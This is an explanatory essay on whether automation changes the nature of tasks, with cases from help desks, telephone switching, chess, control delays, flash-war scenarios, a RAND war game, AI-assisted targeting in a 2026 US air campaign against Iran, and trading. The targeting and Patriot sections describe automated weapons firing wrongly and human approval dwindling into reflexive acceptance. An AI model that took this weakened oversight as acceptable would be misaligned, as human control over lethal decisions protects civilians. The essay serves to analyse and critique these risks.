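# Does automating a human task change the task itself?

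## What a task is, and what would count as changing its nature

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Welding robots in car plants and payroll software are examples. Scholars disagree about whether this changes the work. Some hold that the machine does the same job faster or at lower cost, so the job does not need to be re-examined. Others hold that the work changes, because people now need different abilities to do well or because things go wrong in new ways.

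A computer help desk shows what the disagreement is about. Crowston and Bolici use it as their running example in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, taking their description of the job from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database lists sixteen tasks for a "computer user support specialist", and the first is answering users' questions about software and hardware. If a program takes over the answering, somebody must still notice the problem, gather the information the program needs, explain the diagnosis to the user and carry out the repair. Another of the sixteen tasks is overseeing the daily performance of the systems, and a shift in the kind of complaint users bring can be an early sign that a system has changed. If the program receives all the complaints, the specialists need another way to find out. It is not obvious whether the program has taken over one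 task or has broken it up and created several new ones.

Whether automation changes a task depends on what one means by a task. Crowston and Bolici, following job analysts, define it as a process by which a worker turns inputs into outputs that matter to the goals of the job. They divide an information-handling task into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They note that a machine may take over any of these steps. This division describes the inside of a task well but is less useful for describing its surroundings, which matter a great deal, so a different division works better for comparing cases.

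Under that division, a task has a goal, a method, a setting and a human part. At the help desk, the goal is a working computer. The method might be a specialist asking questions and drawing on experience, or a program matching the complaint against thousands of earlier ones. The setting includes whatever the work has to deal with, such as rivals and other programs. The human part includes both the user who describes the fault and the staff.

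The setting is the easiest of these to overlook. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on markets, traffic and online communities in which people and programs act side by side. Results for the whole group can differ from those of an all-human group because programs behave differently, even when nobody knows they are present. People who know or suspect that programs are present may also change their own behaviour. A person whose own work has not been automated can therefore keep doing it the same way and find that it no longer works.

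### The economists' task model

An increasingly prominent approach in economics starts from tasks as fixed units. To make a car, a firm has to design it, buy parts, assemble them and weld them, and it gives each of these tasks to whoever or whatever does it most cheaply. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out the model in full. With a single kind of worker, the amount *y* of a task that gets done is

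y = ψₗℓ + ψₖk

where ℓ is the labour that the firm puts into the task, *k* is the equipment or software made for it, and the two ψs are their productivities. The two terms simply add up, which makes labour and capital perfect substitutes inside the task. Let *w* be the wage and 1/*q* the cost of a unit of the equipment. One unit of the finished task then costs w/ψₗ if a person does it and 1/(ψₖq) if a machine does, and the firm automates when

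w/ψₗ > 1/(ψₖq).

At a hypothetical firm, a specialist who earns 30 dollars an hour and answers six questions an hour costs 5 dollars a question. If the cost of a program's answer falls from 8 dollars to 6, the firm changes nothing, but if it falls from 5.10 dollars to 4.90, the firm sends every question to the program.

The firm then saves money, which Restrepo calls the productivity effect, and workers lose the task, which he calls the displacement effect. The model has fit data well. Restrepo reports that he and Daron Acemoglu studied US industries in the 1990s and 2000s and found that a move from no robots to ten per thousand workers was associated with a 12.5 per cent rise in an industry's value added, a 6.25 per cent fall in its employment, and a drop of five percentage points in labour's share of its income. They got these results without needing to know whether robot welding is a different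 kind of activity from welding by hand.

The model is less rigid than its equation suggests. Restrepo claims perfect substitution only for "narrowly defined tasks", and he mentions two ways to relax that assumption: the machine may need other workers to tend it, and some customers may prefer a person. The model also allows for new tasks, which raise the demand for labour and can offset displacement. Economists can even relabel tasks at will, so that assembling one product counts as a different task from assembling another.

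An economist could therefore easily describe the altered help desk as one automated task plus a few new ones. But in the model, the creation of new tasks is a separate form of technical progress from automation, and Restrepo wants to keep the two apart even when the same invention, such as the computer, brought both. The model doesn't explain why automating a particular task should lead to particular new ones. Researchers in the other tradition study that connection.

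### Fitts's list and the substitution assumption

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the division of labour between the two in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report included eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the statements, which are shortened below.

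| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
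| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate each function that a machine performs better and leave the rest to people. This rule is like the economists' cost condition, but it compares performance instead of price. Both rely on the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can replace a person in a task while everything else stays the same. In 1997 Nadine Sarter and colleagues called this the "substitution myth".

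The sharpest attack came from Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the first half of the title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that refining the list will not help, because "the real effects of automation are qualitative" and automation transforms what people do, forcing them to adapt their skills and routines. On this view, people and computers do not have fixed strengths that a designer can look up and add together, because using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unforeseen. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation work well together instead of who should do what.

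De Winter and Dodou defend the list on historical and scientific grounds. The historical ground is that Fitts and his nine co-authors had foreseen much of this three decades before "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, made such effects famous. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill in manual control. So the 1951 report hardly supports the naive view that critics attach to the list. (Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".) The scientific ground is that the list yields definite predictions about which functions designers will automate, and de Winter and Dodou find that these mostly fit what designers have done. Theories of human and machine as partners yield no such predictions, and it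 is hard to say what observation would count against them.

That second complaint is serious. Nearly anything can confirm the claim that "automation transforms practice", since some habit always changes when new equipment arrives. The claim is also still in use. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) invokes the substitution myth, including Fitts's list, as a warning about AI tools for user interface designers. The claim is useful as a warning only if it could turn out to be false.

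### A test for qualitative change

A task changes qualitatively when automation alters at least one of four things: which skill determines success, which strategies work, how failures happen, or what work people do. This is a working definition for comparing the cases in this reference, and it does not come from the literature.

The last of these needs a restriction, because automation by definition removes some human work and every case would otherwise pass. The people who still have a part in the task must do something different in kind. The economic historians Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, mention robots that scan grocery shelves for missing stock as a simple form of automation that calls for few other changes. If the clerks still refill shelves as before and only stop walking the aisles to check them, the nature of the task has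 not changed by this test. Likewise, a machine that makes the same mistakes less often has not changed how failures happen.

A shift in the mix of work does not by itself count as a change in the nature of a task. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), major technological revolutions have seldom eliminated human work altogether and have instead transformed its composition. That could be true even if every task stayed the same and people just spent more hours on some and fewer on others.

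Judging a change in strategy takes particular care, because a new tactic can be conspicuous without being profitable. In online auctions, some buyers use "sniping" programs that bid at the last moment. These work mainly against amateurs, who raise their bids a little at a time. In the studies that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, snipers gained little or nothing, though some first-time bidders who lost to one became less likely to bid in another auction. The programs have clearly changed the experience of bidding, but it is doubtful that they have changed which strategy is profitable, even if they seem to make patient bidding obsolete.

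Anyone can always deny that a task has changed by describing it more abstractly. If the trader's task is to make money and the chess player's is to win, then neither high-frequency trading (automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less) nor the strongest chess engine has changed either task. If a task is instead described down to the movement of the fingers, even a new keyboard changes it. Neither description helps us judge whether automation has changed a task, because each settles the answer in advance.

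The remedy is to choose the level of description before looking at what the machine did, and then ask whether what used to bring success still does. A sensible level is one at which people used to teach the work. Nobody learned to trade by being told to "make money", but someone might have learned from "judge what a share is worth and buy below that", and one can check whether that advice still holds. The choice of level is still a judgment, so two careful observers may choose differently and reach different verdicts, but they will be able to say what they disagree about.

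### Telephone switching

The mechanisation of the American telephone network is a hard case for the test because the machine delivered exactly what the operator had, a connection between two lines. Daugherty describes on the History channel's website how callers in the early exchanges rang the operator and gave the name of the person they wanted, and the operator plugged a cord into that person's socket on the switchboard. Callers later asked for a number. With the dial telephone, each turn of the caller's rotary dial moved switching equipment at the exchange, with no local operator involved.

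AT&T, the company that ran most of the network, had a particular reason to want this. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, point out that the *N*th subscriber to join an exchange adds *N* − 1 possible connections. The total is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, or 4,950 for a hundred subscribers and almost 50 million for ten thousand subscribers, about the most that one exchange typically served. As networks grew, operators had to learn more switchboard positions, and calls had to pass through more operators. By the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and the company was the largest employer in the United States.

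Dialling is one of the clearest historical cases of a technology replacing workers. Feigenbaum and Gross call it explicitly labour-replacing, and after a city switched to dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Ten years later, the operators who had lost their jobs were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Later cohorts of young women found other jobs, many of them as secretaries in industries that had not employed secretaries before. But these findings concern the labour market, and they would be much the same whether or not the task had changed.

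At the level of description at which a company trained its telephone operators, the task was to connect the caller to the person asked for. Automation kept that goal and made the method mechanical. There were no opponents, so there was no strategy to upset. But the operator had been responsible for finding the right line, and now the caller had to know the number and enter it correctly. A call could now fail because the caller misdialed, rather than because an operator misplaced a cord. This is a qualitative change on the test, though a narrow one, and it is easy to miss if one looks only at what the company bought and whom it dismissed. In the terms of the task model, it resembles Restrepo's relaxed case, in which capital needs other workers alongside it, except that the caller is unpaid.

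Inside AT&T the change was much wider. Manual switching had shaped the company's prices, accounting, billing and customer relations, among much else. In their study of the obstacles to mechanisation, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that automation paid only once the business and the technology had adapted to each other. Mechanical switching was invented in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. The delay was partly organisational, but the equipment was also unprofitable in small markets for a long time. Feigenbaum and Gross draw a lesson for the economists' model, which typically treats tasks as independent: a task may be narrow and well defined, yet so entangled with others that no firm can automate it and leave everything else unchanged.

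### Games

People making a telephone call don't care how it is connected. In games, however, the method matters, as the philosopher Bernard Suits explained in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A golfer's aim, described without reference to golf, is to get a small ball into a hole in the ground. The efficient way would be to carry it there and drop it in, but someone who did that would not have played golf. Golfers accept rules that forbid it because those rules make the game possible. Suits's short definition of playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

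If Suits is right, one cannot hold the goal of a game fixed and vary the method freely, because the permitted means are part of what the players are trying to do. At a help desk or telephone exchange, the method can change while the goal stays the same. Trading and medicine have rules, as golf does, but their rules protect something other than the activity itself. An illegal trade still makes money, and a treatment given without consent may still cure the patient.

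On Suits's account, a person who secretly consults a chess engine during a tournament game has stopped playing chess, however good the moves are. The engine itself makes legal moves on an ordinary board, so the permitted means are intact, and automating play does not by itself turn chess into a different game. Whether a program can accept rules in the spirit Suits requires, and so whether it plays at all, is a separate question, and the test does not depend on the answer. Automation may still change which moves and which kinds of preparation win within the rules. Suits's definition fixes the level at which to describe a game, but assessing changes in strategy requires looking at what players do.

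### How gradual gains produce abrupt effects

Machines mostly improve by degrees. A difference of degree becomes a difference in kind only if some mechanism turns one into the other. The cost condition in the task model is a simple mechanism of this sort, since the program's price fell smoothly but the work switched all at once from the person to the program. Competition for a single prize is another. If only the first to arrive gets anything, a lead of a microsecond is worth as much as a lead of an hour.

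The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known general account in "More Is Different", a short article in *Science* in 1972. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out many billions of times a second and so has no lasting orientation. Heavier molecules of similar shape do this more slowly. A sugar molecule, with some tens of atoms, in practice never does it, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. The same laws of physics apply to all these molecules, but handedness is stable in sugar, and a chemist needs a concept for it that would be useless for ammonia. Anderson concluded that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough to work out the behaviour of the whole.

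Tsvetkova and colleagues similarly say that one cannot necessarily deduce the collective results of a mixed group of people and programs from the behaviour of either. The parallel with physics is limited, because sharp transitions are exact only in systems with enormous numbers of parts, and a market may have only a dozen pricing programs. A claim that a given line of work has a threshold therefore needs evidence from that work.

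An apparent threshold can also be a product of how performance is measured. Researchers argued about this at length in the case of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models scored about as well as guesswork and larger ones suddenly did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer earns a point only when every part of it is right, steady improvement in the parts looks like a sudden jump in the total score.

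If someone gets each digit of a seven-digit telephone number right with probability *p*, independently of the others, they get the whole number right with probability *p*⁷. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.99 increases the chance of reaching the right person from 21 per cent to 93 per cent. A score that gave partial credit for each digit would rise only from 80 per cent to 99 per cent.

Those papers concern models that are now several generations old, and by 2025 the argument was no longer mainly about the choice of score. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points, and found that on some tasks the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, with little in between. Greater scale gradually raised the odds of landing in the successful cluster, so an individual series of models could show a real jump even though the underlying probabilities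 had changed smoothly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell returned to Anderson's sense of "emergence" and argued that a sudden rise in a score is not enough to qualify. They would want evidence that the system has reorganised itself internally, so that a new and simpler description explains what it does. The question is still open, and it now concerns mechanisms more than the shape of a curve.

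The warning about measures applies only partly to automation. A test designer can choose whether to give credit for a nearly correct answer, but a caller who dials six of seven digits correctly still reaches a stranger. When a trader's profit or a patient's survival depends on an all-or-nothing result, the jump in performance is a feature of the task, even if no part of the machine has improved more than slightly.

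## Decisions that must be made faster than people can make them

Speed can change the task of keeping something under control, such as a boat or a battle, even though it doesn't change a task like adding numbers. Whoever is in control works from information that is already slightly old, and if it gets too old, their efforts make things worse. In simple cases one can calculate how old is too old.

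### Late corrections

Suppose a helmsman wants to hold a boat on a heading, and call the angle by which it is off course *x*. The helmsman steers against the error, but noticing it and moving the rudder take time, so at time *t* the boat responds to the error of *d* seconds earlier. The textbook model is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − d)

where *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is 0.5 per second, the boat turns back at a rate of half the observed error per second. Without a delay, any positive *k* brings the boat back on course, and a larger *k* does so sooner. With a delay, the boat settles only if

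k·d < π/2, or about 1.57.

At this limit, the boat would swing from side to side forever in swings of constant size. Such a swing can be written as x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the boat swings. The left side of the equation becomes −ω sin(ωt) and the right side −k cos(ωt − ωd). The two match if ω = k and ωd = π/2, because a cosine that lags by a quarter of a cycle is a sine. The limit is therefore k·d = π/2, where the helmsman's information is a quarter of a cycle old. As the boat passes through the correct heading, the helmsman is still reacting to the widest error and pushes the boat off course again with full force.

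With a delay of 1 second, corrections are stable up to a strength of about 1.57 per second, and with a delay of 10 milliseconds, up to about 157 per second. Even slightly exceeding the limit makes the swings grow. With the one-second delay, a strength of 1.5 halves the swings about every 21 seconds, while a strength of 1.6 doubles them about every 53 seconds.

A slow helmsman can stay safe by steering gently if errors stay the same size until somebody corrects them, but many errors grow by themselves. If the boat also veers further off course at a rate of *a* times its present error, the equation becomes dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d), where *k* is how strongly the helmsman corrects and *d* is the delay. No value of *k* steadies the boat once a·d reaches 1, which means that reacting to the error fails if the error, left alone, would grow to about 2.7 times its size or more during the delay.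 The helmsman then has to anticipate, either by predicting where the boat will be or by deciding beforehand what to do.

Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for the change that occurs when a controller becomes fast enough to stabilize an unstable system, or becomes too slow to keep track of it. A controller that is too slow can suddenly become worse than useless. Sandberg applies the idea to politics as well as machinery. An empire cannot hold a province if its troops take longer to arrive from the capital than rebels take to dig in, and one remedy is to give local governors the power to respond.

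Sandberg adds that nothing changes if the controller and the thing it controls speed up equally. The same is true in the model. If events become ten times faster and the delay ten times shorter, k·d and a·d stay the same. So the claim that an activity "is getting faster" means little unless we know which parts of it are speeding up.

In two of Sandberg's examples, machines did not take over an existing job, because no person could have done the work fast enough. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could do that by the early 1970s, and faster computing has since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. In Japan, an earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which is possible only because detection, transmission and reaction together take less time than the wave takes to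 arrive.

Sandberg is equally interested in the limits of fast computing. Large objects respond slowly however quickly the command arrives, and nobody can make a good decision until the necessary information comes in. Both limits apply to war, which involves many large objects and a lot of missing information.

### The "flash war" argument

Like airbags, a warship's missile defences may have to act faster than people can. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have used automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, because several missiles may arrive at once and leave a crew almost no time to respond. On a US Navy warship, people switch on the automatic mode, and the system then detects incoming weapons and shoots them down. Scharre worries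 about what would happen if this kind of combat spread from the defence of a single ship to a whole front.

He set out the argument in 2016 in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, and has developed it since. It starts from competition, which gives each side a reason to hand decisions to machines even if it doesn't trust them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked what his country should do if its rivals "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Each side's machines would then meet enemy machines that nobody could test them against, because enemies don't share their software. Two programs that work well alone may set off harmful reactions in each other, as trading programs seem to have done in the American share-price crash of 6 May 2010. A fault in one weapon is also likely to be present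 in every copy of it, whereas thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake at the same moment. The two sides could end up in a war that neither had chosen before their commanders understood what was happening.

Scharre called this a "flash war" in the *Foreign Policy* article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Regulators can halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, but war has, in Scharre's words, "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Ending such a war could be as hard as preventing it. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

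Scharre's main evidence from combat is the record of the Patriot, an American air defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March one Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly failed. The operator, whose approval the system needed, accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. The army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in an automatic firing mode, and it launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the campaign's only eleven Patriot engagements.

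Human approval did not prevent the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, but people did stop the batteries afterwards. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. That seems right, but the incident is evidence of a narrower danger than a flash war. No enemy machine was responding to the Patriot's fire, so the errors did not compound. Scharre cites no war in which opposing machines have compounded each other's errors, and in the interview he says large-scale combat at machine speed is several decades away.

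Sandberg's point about large objects also weakens the comparison with markets. Programs can exchange thousands of trades in a second because a trade is only a message, whereas ships and aircraft have to travel and somebody has to reload them. Escalation at market speed is easiest to imagine in cyber and electronic warfare, where both attack and defence are software. Junichi Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan in 2020, regards removing people from decisions there as unavoidable, because the defence would fail if it waited for them.

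On the other hand, a sudden war might not require autonomous weapons. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in May 2024. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and nobody could say afterwards exactly what caused the war. If something like this is possible, a ban on autonomous weapons would not be enough to prevent it.

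The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes building circuit breakers into military AI, like those on stock exchanges, that would automatically restrict what the AI may do once fighting passes a set intensity. Sandberg's doubts about the market version apply here too: a breaker stops the events its designers described in advance and may let everything else through. A worse problem in war is that an army can halt only its own machines while the enemy keeps shooting, whereas an exchange can halt all its traders at once.

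### RAND's war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, studied this problem through a game with human players, which they describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia, where China faced the United States and its allies and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but still had people aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly kept the decisions for people and sent machines to the front.

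In Fukuda's account of the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy. China's AI responded by sending a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, and the damaged fleets withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side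 said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda gives speed a smaller role. He blames the obscure reasoning behind the machines' moves and the low psychological barrier to attacking something with nobody on board. The Americans had time to puzzle over the lone destroyer, and more time might not have helped them. On his account, the game is better evidence that machines make it harder for enemies to read each other's signals than that they act too fast for people to control.

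Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve, a threat they could not have made without the machines. RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. The American and Japanese side chose the safer arrangement, but lost the initiative to China as a result.

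RAND calls the study "exploratory", and Fukuda notes that the outcome of a war game depends on who plays it. To show how much of the escalation came from the machines, researchers would need to repeat the game with the same crisis but have people make all the decisions.

### Choosing targets in the Iran war

Target selection is a less speculative case. The United States began a large air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026, and used AI to help choose what to strike. Defense One (2026) lists the usual steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff use the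 plan to write orders for the units.

Project Maven shortens some of these steps. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear only briefly (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). It has since grown into a system for managing targets and much of the battle. The software company Palantir makes the current version. Katrina Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) reports that it draws on more than 150 data sources and, according to people familiar with the operations, uses Anthropic's language model Claude.

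US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of bombing Iran, according to Manson, or one every 86 seconds. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that they had carried out 5,500 strikes after 11 days. After three weeks, the pace settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a count from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Newsmax cites. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, said that the coalition fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria needed six months for about 2,000 strikes, a number that the United States reached in Iran in four days. Her remarks, from the *Financial Times*, appear in Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

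These figures measure how fast the United States bombed, not how fast anyone made decisions. The two wars were very different, and a campaign can open quickly because planners prepared its target list long before. For example, Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a former senior US defence official's view that a girls' primary school struck in the Iranian city of Minab may have been on target lists for years, and that somebody should have flagged it before the strike. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

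In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The later figure is at least ten times the number of targets US forces were striking each day by the third week. If the processing and strike figures are both right, such a campaign is now limited by how fast people can check targets or forces can attack them, rather than by how fast targets can be found.

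It is much harder to establish how long the checking takes. In earlier conflicts, planners would print out documents and wait hours or days for a senior commander's approval, according to an expert whom Singh cites, and AI could cut the whole cycle to minutes or even seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, likewise said that AI turned work of hours or days into seconds. Neither account gives the time an officer spends looking at one target. Newsbeast reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described an aim of 1,000 good decisions an hour. We can tell almost nothing from that rate about how carefully officers review each decision unless we know how many share the work. A single officer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while a hundred officers would have six minutes.

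The armed forces advertise the speed but dispute that it has weakened human control. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop, and US policy requires people to select every target. Critics answer that formal approval can mean little. Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged those targets. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One targeter's story does not show how common this habit is, and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

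### Where the saved time goes

Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI handles the first screening of incoming data, which lets human analysts concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. If so, AI gives people more time for judgement.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred analysts each work ten hours a day and spend 50 minutes screening and 10 minutes reviewing each target, so together they get through 1,000 targets a day. Software then cuts the screening to 5 minutes. The analysts can still handle 1,000 targets and review each for 55 minutes, or keep the 10-minute review and handle 4,000. The software is the same in both cases, and the commander chooses whether to use the time saved for more careful review or for more targets.

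Commanders have strong reasons to use the time Maven saves for more strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US officers value Maven's speed because relentless strikes keep Iran from rebuilding its forces. This is a feedback shift in Sandberg's sense, with Iran as the controller that cannot keep up. The advantage lasts only while one side is faster, and a commander who uses the saved time for longer reviews loses some of it.

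A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that, to protect judgement, people should make the important decisions before the fast phase begins, with full information and no time pressure, instead of approving actions in the few seconds that a live engagement allows. They would be like the helmsman who sets the course beforehand. The commentary contrasts Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran nine months earlier, in which the strikes lasted under an hour. Deciding in advance suits a short raid on fixed sites. But a campaign that lasts for weeks keeps turning up targets that nobody considered at the start, and the early decisions can only give general rules for those.

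Good records could help show which view is right. If the saved time goes into judgement, reviewers should spend longer on each target after the software arrives, and they should still reject bad targets at the same rate on busy days. If rejections nearly stop as the volume rises, the review has become a formality. An army could also add known errors, such as a mislabelled school, to the targets under review and count how many its officers catch. Civilian deaths per strike would be the most important measure but the hardest to interpret, because the mix of targets changes too.

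The evidence on harm so far is discouraging for the armed forces' case, though not conclusive. Namir Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia, from December 2017, reduced harm to civilians. The number of strikes that involved the software is secret, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor who lost an arm said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. In either case, the detection gave the commander another decision to make during the raid and no extra time to make it.

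### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

In a nuclear war, the time leaders have to decide depends on how long a missile takes to arrive. Sandberg estimates that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough for the two leaders to talk by telephone, and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Leaders may feel they have to decide within that time even if their country could retaliate later. Scharre explains that the United States and Russia have both built forces that should survive a first strike, but a major attack could still put the victim at a severe disadvantage, so each has a reason to launch while the enemy's missiles are in the air.

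Computers might give a leader more time to decide by speeding up the detection of a launch, the checking of the warning and its delivery, though they can't lengthen the missile's flight. If those steps took 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight, halving them would double the leader's time from 10 minutes to 20. On a five-minute flight, the gain would be a few minutes at most. Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for using AI here, both to give leaders more time and to make warnings more reliable. This case is stronger than the one for target selection in at least one way, because there is only one decision to make, so nobody can use the time saved to work through a longer list of targets.

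James Johnson takes the opposite view. In his article on AI and strategic decisions, he argues that such tools would be fundamentally destabilising, even if they only gave advice, because they would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

The best-known example in favour of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Doctrine required him to report an attack. But he knew that the system was new, he thought it absurd to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the early-warning radars had detected nothing when he checked. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

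That fairly described the software of 1983 and most software in 2016. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, objects that today's language models have a lot of context and can reason about why an enemy might launch only five missiles. Her objection considerably weakens the argument from Petrov, though a model would also need good reason to distrust the sensors that supply its information.

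Petrov's radar check could contradict the satellite warning only once the missiles should have come over the horizon. Neither greater intelligence nor a faster computer would have made that moment come sooner.

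## Trading, from judging prices to being first

Unlike the helmsman in the delay model, who only has to be fast enough to hold a course, traders who want the same cheap shares have to be faster than each other, so a firm can never safely stop getting faster. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. The large markets are now almost entirely electronic, and success at some firms now depends on getting orders in first rather than on judging prices.

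### How a standing offer goes stale

Most stock exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

| Offer | Price | Shares | Place in the queue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | 500 | 1st |
| Sell | $10.01 | 300 | 2nd |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 | 1st |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 | 1st |
| Buy | $9.98 | 600 | 1st |

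Nothing trades yet, because no buyer will pay what any seller asks. Then an order arrives to buy 300 shares at up to $10.01. The exchange's computer fills it from the cheapest offers first and, where prices are equal, from the oldest. The buyer gets 200 shares from the first seller and 100 from the second, all at $10.01. The computer handles messages about any one stock strictly one at a time, so a request to cancel an offer has to wait its turn too.

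A market maker is a firm that keeps offers to buy and to sell in the book. If it buys a share at $9.99 and sells it at $10.01, it earns the 2-cent gap, called the spread. An investor who trades with the market maker pays half the spread, measured from the midpoint of $10.00, and in return can trade immediately instead of waiting for somebody with the opposite need. A market is called liquid if people can trade a lot at once without moving the price much.

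Market makers have always risked dealing with people who know more than they do, such as a buyer who has heard about a takeover. Public news creates a different risk. Suppose share prices jump in Chicago, and every firm can work out that this share is now worth $10.02. The market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 is stale, meaning that the news has made its price too low. The market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy, and the first message to reach the exchange's computer wins. If a buyer's message wins, traders call it sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage because the profit depends on latency, the delay between an event and a firm's response.

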